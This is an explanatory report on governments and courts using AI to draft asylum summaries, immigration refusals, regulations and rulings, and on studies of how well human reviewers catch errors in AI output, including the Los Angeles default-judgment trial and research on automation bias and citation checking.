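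In April 2026 the Home Office gave all asylum caseworkers the AI tool that summarises asylum interviews. Specialists no longer screen every summary. Government replies to information requests, reported in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), show that specialists had checked 203 summaries by July and failed 45 of them (22%). Of the 56 summaries that went to a second review, 30 failed, about 15% of the original 203.

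If the Home Office chose the 203 summaries at random, the true first-stage failure rate is probably between 17% and 28%. That is well above the pilot's 9%, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. In the later checks, a summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or scores badly for factual consistency. Reviewers also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a low score for this alone can't fail a summary. The pilot counted missing information as a reason for removal, so the newer test may be more lenient on omissions.

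The sample also covered only about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases in those months, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. The Home Office has not published the number of summaries. Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth. If roughly 15% of the summaries were unfit for use, caseworkers either missed nearly all the bad ones or did not report them.

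In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, Norris (2026), then the minister responsible for asylum, pointed to caseworkers' duty to read all the evidence before deciding and to regular quality checks on whether they considered every document. Illingworth objects that the pilot saved time on reviewing transcripts, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. That goes a little too far, since people can read a long document faster when they already know its outline, and some caseworkers said they used the summary as a refresher. But caseworkers who spend a third less time on the transcript have less chance of noticing what the summary omitted.

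The pilot version also had no references to the transcript, because its designers wanted to keep the tool simple. A caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search the whole interview for its source, and some caseworkers said the lack of references reduced the time they saved.

Claimants are best placed to spot a mistake, but while they can correct the record of their interview, they can't see the summary, and the Home Office does not tell them that it uses AI. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by the campaign group Open Rights Group, calls for the Home Office to suspend both tools and commission an independent audit. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, lawyers hired by the group argued in March that the department may have a heightened duty to investigate how well the tools work before using them on asylum claims. No court appears to have ruled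 on that argument.

The policy search tool has been checked less since its full rollout in July 2025. Norris said in April 2026 that experts were still testing it, but his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that the testing had stopped. In the pilot, caseworkers had to open the full policy note as well as the AI answer. Anyone who tried to open the note cited in the Moroccan woman's refusal would have found that it did not exist, whether or not AI had supplied the reference.

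The borders inspector may look into both tools and has asked the Open Rights Group for more information while planning next year's inspections, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

### A health scientist who supposedly built robot panels

Kémy Adé has a doctorate in the immunology of aging and was a research fellow at McMaster University in Ontario. Powell (2026) writes in a newspaper column that Canada's immigration department refused Adé permanent residence in February 2026 because her job duties did not match the work experience she had claimed.

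Canada's immigration department rejected an applicant based on job duties that were not hers, including "wiring and assembling control circuits, building control and robot panels", according to *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, a Slashdot post by haroldbasset that quotes the Toronto Star. The Star believed this was the first time the department had explicitly mentioned generative AI in a refusal.

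The post says the department's AI invented the duties, which is plausible. But the duties resemble those of a real electrical job, so the software or an officer could also have mixed up two applicants' files. Either way, an officer who compared the reasons with Adé's application should have seen that they described someone else.

In its 2025 briefing note for Parliament, *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, IRCC said that officers make every refusal "after thorough review" and that it did not allow generative AI tools such as ChatGPT "in support of decision-making on client applications". The policy may have changed before February, or the department may distinguish between processing an application and deciding it. That distinction matters little here, because the description of Adé's job was the reason for refusing her.

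Adé could recognize the error at once because the refusal listed the duties. If the officer had written only that her experience was insufficient, Adé might have assumed the department had read her file and disagreed with her.

### Transport regulations in twenty minutes

The US Department of Transportation writes rules on aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains. In January 2026 ProPublica reported, from department records and interviews with six employees, that the department planned to draft regulations with a version of Google's Gemini. "We want good enough," said Gregory Zerzan, the department's top lawyer. He told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and he wanted rules to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days.

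At a demonstration the previous month, more than 100 employees heard that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. The presenter asked the audience for a topic and generated what looked like a notice proposing a new rule. One employee recalled that it lacked the text that would go into the code of regulations. The presenter was not very worried about invented material because staff would catch it. One employee took this to mean their job would be to "proofread this machine product".

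Checking a regulation takes more than proofreading, because a rule writer has to know whether the cited studies exist and support the rule, and whether the rule conflicts with existing law. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since the start of 2025, including more than 100 lawyers, so fewer people were available to make these checks.

Regulations get more outside scrutiny than individual decisions. An American agency must normally publish a proposed rule, accept public comments and respond to the significant ones. Airlines, pipeline companies and safety groups have the resources to look up every source. But they are most likely to check the parts that affect them, and they can't easily notice a risk that the draft omits. The department had already used AI to draft one aviation rule, but it was still unpublished in January, so nobody outside the department could judge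 it.

The four uses compare as follows.

| Use | Who checks the AI text | What they can check it against | Time available | Known problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nevada unemployment appeals | Referee | Hearing evidence and documents | 10 to 30 minutes | Wrong law and overlooked documents in testing |
| UK asylum summaries | Caseworker; experts check a small sample | Full interview transcript | About 49 minutes for the transcript in the pilot | 9% removed in the pilot; 22% of a later sample failed |
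| Canadian permanent residence | Immigration officer | The application | Unknown | Refusal described a different job |
| US transport regulations | Rule writers, then the White House and the public | Studies, existing law and public comments | 30 days planned from idea to White House review | Demonstration draft lacked the regulation's text |

### Official documents with invented sources

Governments have also published policy documents that cite nonexistent works. South Africa withdrew a draft national AI policy in 2026 for this reason. The draft was not binding, but it was meant for public comment, and readers could not assess proposals whose evidence they could not find.

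In May 2025 a commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on children's health. The news site NOTUS found that seven of its cited sources did not exist, and an epidemiologist said she had not written a paper listed under her name. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and issued a corrected version instead of withdrawing the report. Officials said the substance had not changed, but this is a poor defense if the nonexistent studies were meant to support it.

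Journalists can catch reference errors in policy papers because the papers are public and the references are easy to look up. An agency has little excuse for leaving this job to the press, since it could check a paper's reference list in an afternoon. Errors in a refusal letter are less likely to be caught because the letter may have only one outside reader.

### Do government rules require a check of the text?

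Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds most federal departments. It covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgment, so it can apply to an AI summary. Under the June 2025 revision, a department must assess a system's likely impact before using it and place it in one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision. Departments must also test and monitor their systems, give people a meaningful explanation of decisions and tell them how to challenge them.

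These protections are useful, but the directive does not expressly require an official to compare each AI-written statement with the file. A department could complete the impact assessment, have an officer sign every refusal, and still send someone a letter about the wrong job. The duty to explain gives the person a chance to catch that error, but only after the refusal. IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* is even more general, committing the immigration department to values such as transparency and accountability.

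The main US federal policy is M-25-21, a memo the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It sets extra requirements for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. Agencies must test such systems in advance, assess and monitor them, train their operators, provide human oversight and give affected people a way to seek human review. A tool that drafts federal benefit decisions would probably count as high-impact, but one that drafts regulations might not, because officials could say they based the rule on their own judgment. The memo does not cover Nevada's state agencies.

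Britain's AI Playbook asks departments to keep "meaningful human control" over AI at the right stages, but it is guidance, not law. The Open Rights Group found that the Home Office had made no effort to make its asylum tools follow the playbook.

| Rule or practice | What a human must do | Must someone check each AI-written text? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canada's directive | Make the final decision at the two highest impact levels | Not expressly |
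| US memo M-25-21 | Oversee high-impact systems | Not expressly |
| UK AI Playbook | Keep meaningful control at the right stages | Not expressly |
| Home Office practice | Read all the evidence and decide | No separate check of the summary |
| Nevada's plan | Review and approve each ruling | Yes, but without a published method |

Nevada has the least detailed written policy of the governments compared here, but its plan comes closest to requiring that someone check the text. The other rules mostly regulate the AI system or reserve the decision for a person. An agency can satisfy them with an official's signature, which doesn't show whether the official checked the text against the record.

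A more useful rule would require the software to link every factual statement in a draft to a page of the file, and require the official to open each link that matters to the outcome. A Nevada referee could check ten such facts, at a minute each, within the shortest review time the agency expects. The rule would have caught the claim that Adé had worked on robot panels, since no page of her application could support it.

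Links can't show what a draft leaves out. To catch omissions, the Home Office could send claimants the summary along with the interview record, which they can already correct. Many would need a translation, and waiting for replies would use up some of the time the tool saves. But a claimant who told the interviewer about two attacks would notice if the summary mentioned only one.

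## Whether human reviewers catch errors

Almost every rule on AI drafting relies on a person to compare the text with its sources, but few researchers have measured how well people do this. The most useful study examined how well a court had checked debt cases in Los Angeles, then tested whether an AI tool helped people check them better.

### An audit of default judgments

Defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, so court staff are usually the only people who check the creditor's claim. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff review as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment a year. It estimates that the court's attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each. In that time they must verify more than a dozen legal requirements in files that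 average about 55 pages.

The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had already granted judgment to a debt buyer, a company that buys unpaid debts and collects them. Three law students independently reviewed each case using a detailed written guide, and the majority view counted. The students took 14.1 minutes per case on average.

They found that the court should have refused judgment in 4% of the cases, for example because the creditor had sued too late or left out essential evidence. In 10%, the court should have reduced the amount because the request did not match the original complaint. In 32%, the creditor should have corrected an error first, such as an address that its evidence did not support.

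If the 4% rate applied to all 30,000 requests, the court would wrongly grant about 1,200 judgments a year. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 8%.

The audit did not test AI, but it shows how little a human review may achieve in four minutes. The researchers chose 92 of the cases only because a creditor had requested judgment. The court granted judgment in all 92, including six with a defect that should have prevented it. The students had more time than the court, but they also had a checklist and two colleagues repeating their work, so time probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

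### A trial with 66 law students

Worledge and colleagues then built a tool called the Default Assistant, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It checks each case against seven requirements, such as whether the creditor sued in time and can show who has owned the debt. The software finds the relevant pages, and the model copies out the passages it needs. The software looks for those passages in the original file and discards any it can't find. The model then recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation and links to the highlighted passages.

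The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the tool. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Students with the tool judged about 94% of the requirements correctly, compared with about 88% for the others, a gain of 5.3 percentage points (6.0% in relative terms). They were also 25.9% faster. Both differences were statistically significant.

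The counts in the table are worked out from the published percentages. Each group completed 204 case reviews, which contained 89 defects in total.

| Result | Without the tool | With the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defects caught, all types | 67 of 89 | 75 of 89 |
| Cases that the court should refuse | 8 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Requests that did not match the complaint | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Sound requirements wrongly rejected | About 145 | About 77 |
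| Average time per requirement | About 49 seconds | About 37 seconds |

Most of the improvement in accuracy came from fewer false alarms. Students with the tool wrongly rejected about 70 fewer sound requirements than students without it, but caught only eight more defects. Six of those eight were requests that did not match the complaint. For debtors' addresses, students with the tool caught one fewer defect, though a difference of one means little.

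The checklist and the extra time may have helped more than the AI. Students without the AI caught 8 of the 11 most serious defects, while the court had caught none of the six in its 92 requests.

### What the students did when the tool was wrong

The Default Assistant alone would have judged about 93% of the requirements correctly. Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some. On the items that the assistant got wrong, students who never saw its advice did slightly better than those who did, and this effect appeared across the requirements.

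Students also overruled correct recommendations. The tool alone would have made about 105 mistakes, and the students using it made about 91. If they caught more than half of the tool's mistakes, close to 40 of those 91 must have come from overruling the tool when it was right. Human review reduced the total by only about 14 mistakes, and the researchers did not show that this improvement was statistically significant.

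The students were new to this work, while court staff may have handled hundreds of cases. Experienced staff might spot bad recommendations sooner or gain less from good ones. The trial was also too short to show whether people check less carefully after months of mostly correct advice. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court, which could answer both questions.

The trial covered one type of case and a tool built for checking. Students saw a yes-or-no answer to a fixed question, next to a passage the software had already found in the file. Someone reviewing a chatbot's draft ruling has no fixed list of questions and often has to find the sources first, so they may well catch a smaller share of errors than the students did.

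### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, can make a decision unlawful as well as wrong. Zerilli et al. warn in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* that officials who trust a system blindly risk improperly handing over a choice that the law requires them to make.

*Man and machine* (2026) reviews studies of judges who receive computerized risk scores, which estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. It concludes that the available evidence does not suggest automation bias, or over-reliance on the scores. In the first randomized trial in real courts, judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without scores. Other studies found that judges often overrode the scores, and one found that the scores' influence declined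 over time.

However, a draft is very different from a risk score, which gives a judge one recommendation and leaves the judge to supply the reasons. A draft supplies the reasons too, in language that a tired judge could sign. *Man and machine* also describes experiments in which judges showed anchoring, meaning that their answers shifted toward a figure they had seen first. A draft that proposes an outcome might have the same effect.

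People can also reject much of a machine's advice without picking out the bad advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's research center, asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases and were no more likely to reject it when the system was biased.

Expertise may help reviewers catch errors. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article by researchers in this field, notes that British child welfare experts corrected faulty algorithmic advice. In the researchers' own experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

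### Explanations and sources

An explanation often makes a wrong answer more convincing, though in principle it should help a reader spot the mistake by giving them more to check. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this on 308 American adults, who answered difficult factual questions after seeing a response from a fictional AI model. The researchers varied whether the answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

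| What came with the AI's wrong answer | Participants who still answered correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 21.8% |
| Explanation only | 17.2% |
| Sources only | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% |

Sources helped reviewers catch errors, but most of the benefit disappeared when an explanation came with them, as it normally does in an AI-drafted brief or ruling.

Of the 308 participants, 189 did not click on any of the source links, although the researchers had found the sources to be real and generally accurate. When the AI was wrong, even participants who clicked answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. Those who clicked may have been more careful people, so the links may not account for the whole difference.

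When a wrong explanation contradicted itself, 30.3% of participants answered correctly, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent. One contradictory explanation stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A fabricated precedent rarely contains this kind of clue, because the model invents a holding that fits the argument.

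The questions were deliberately hard and the participants were not lawyers, so these percentages do not predict how many fake cases a judge would miss. But the findings support the design of the Default Assistant, which shows the exact passage on the original page. A reviewer who has to open a link and search a long document is more likely to skip the check.

Worledge and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment with 206 law students that compared two kinds of AI help with reading legal complaints. Highlighting the important passages cut the time taken by 30% with no measured loss of quality. Summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting keeps readers in the original document, which they may choose not to go back to when they have a summary.

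### Whether people check at all

In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026), 380 Indian law students reported how often they checked AI-generated citations by hand. Students who had come across fabricated citations several times gave themselves an average score of 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for students who had never come across one. More than half of all students said they checked only "sometimes".

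Discovering a fake case may teach students to check, but students who check more will also find more fakes. The survey asked about both at the same time, so it can't show which came first. A third factor, such as using AI more often or having a demanding teacher, could also lead to both.

The answers also depend on students' memory and honesty, and the researchers used a convenience sample, meaning students who were easy to recruit. To test whether discovering a fake citation changes behavior, a law school could let a randomly chosen half of a class discover one in an exercise, then secretly count how many citations each half checks in a later assignment.

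Knowing the penalty did not ensure that students checked regularly. In the same survey, 81.6% knew that submitting invented cases could lead to contempt of court, but 71.1% had received no formal training on the ethical use of AI.

Evidence on people without legal training is more limited. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined 153 accounts on Reddit by people who had used AI for legal problems. A minority compared answers from several models, and some asked other users to assess the advice before they acted on it. Most accounts mentioned no check. Some of those writers may have checked without saying so, but the pattern fits what judges report about unrepresented litigants. Comparing chatbots is weak protection, since two models can give the same wrong statement of the law.

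Catching errors in a draft does not protect the court if the uncorrected version is filed. In *JMOR Properties v. Artist Alley Townhomes*, a Florida appeal, a lawyer said he had spotted the invented authorities in an AI draft and written a corrected version. According to GovInsider's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, the uncorrected draft was filed instead. The two American judges whose staff posted unreviewed rulings had a similar problem, because their review process did not control which version became public.

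### Judges and officials

The largest experiment with sitting judges took place in Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (*Courts of Tomorrow*, 2026) worked with the country's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, an assistant that searches Pakistani judgments and statutes and links its answers to the passages it finds. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first received the tool and six lectures on using it, including practice in checking its output against sources. The second received the tool and a general course on law and technology, and the third received only the general course.

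Judges who received the targeted training used JudgeGPT far more than those who took the general course. The training also shifted their use from open-ended legal questions, where the risk of invented answers is higher, toward editing and summaries. In a court district where about 20% of judges had received the tool and targeted training, courts resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3% of the average. Appeals per resolved case did not rise.

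An AI model also compared each judge's opinions from before and after the experiment. It rated the later opinion better about 59% of the time for judges with the tool and targeted training, compared with 42% for judges without the tool. Two Pakistani lawyers' combined assessments matched the model's choices 70.6% of the time.

These results are encouraging about speed and writing, but they provide little evidence about how well judges check the tool's work. A judge could rely on a fake precedent without any party noticing or appealing, and a model that compares writing quality may not look up the citations. About a fifth of the judges' prompts asked JudgeGPT for substantive work, such as assessing the right decision or writing the reasoning. The main results do not include how often those answers contained mistakes or how often judges caught them. The researchers collected about 4,000 opinions,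 so someone could look up the citations in a sample of them.

No published experiment appears to have given judges or officials AI drafts with known errors and counted how many they caught. For officials, the closest is the Home Office's asylum pilot, but specialists removed the bad summaries before caseworkers could see them. The altered court briefs that Liu and colleagues used to test software would suit such an experiment, because the researchers already know where the errors are.

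### Does checking cancel the time saved?

Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that the net value of AI to lawyers is often negligible, because greater efficiency brings a correspondingly greater need for manual checking. The net value of an AI draft is roughly the time it saves minus the time someone spends verifying it.

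*Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025) gives two reasons why verification takes so much work: AI models do not understand whether a statement is true, and users cannot see how the models reached it. A lawyer therefore has to check everything. The paper presents this argument as a hypothesis and applies it to research, drafting and document review.

Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a Canadian practitioner's reply, objects that Yuvaraj has no data on how long lawyers take. It also argues that lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos and other people's drafts, and that editing a decent draft is faster than starting from scratch. A reader replied in the comments that invented cases take a long time to rule out, and that conventional research in textbooks and citators rarely creates this problem.

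The Los Angeles trial is evidence against the strongest version of Yuvaraj's hypothesis. Students finished sooner and made fewer mistakes with the tool, even counting the time they spent checking its advice. At the measured speeds, seven requirements would take about 5.8 minutes without the tool and 4.3 minutes with it. But the court's attorneys already spend only about four minutes on a case, so the tool might not save them any time. It might mainly help them review cases more accurately in the same four minutes.

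The trial does not settle the question for drafting, because both groups reviewed documents that someone else had written. By the rough figures given earlier, checking a 20-citation brief by hand takes an hour for fake cases and quotations alone, and more than four hours for a full check. If AI saves three hours of writing, a lawyer who checks everything seems to lose time.

But a careful lawyer would have read those 20 cases anyway. For that lawyer, AI adds only the first check, about an hour in total, and still saves two hours, less any time spent looking for cases that don't exist. The lawyers who lose time are those who used to copy citations from old briefs without reading the cases, a habit that Slaw says litigators have long tolerated. Most of their extra time goes to checking that they already owed the court.

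More accurate models will not automatically reduce the work of checking. If one citation in 100 is false instead of one in five, the lawyer still doesn't know which one it is and has to look up all of them. To save time, each check has to be faster, as it was with the Default Assistant's highlighted passages. LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* reports Yuvaraj's objection that automated checkers may have the same faults as the tools they check. This is a fair objection to a model that only outputs a judgment on a citation, but a weaker one to software that finds the exact words in the original document and shows them to the reviewer.

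The calculation also depends on whose time it includes. *AI Debt* argues that the work of verifying AI output often falls on someone other than the person who used it, so researchers should measure savings across the whole process. If a lawyer saves three hours by filing an unchecked brief, and two opponents and a law clerk each spend 90 minutes investigating its citations, the case takes 90 minutes longer overall, even though the lawyer's own time sheet would show a saving of three hours.
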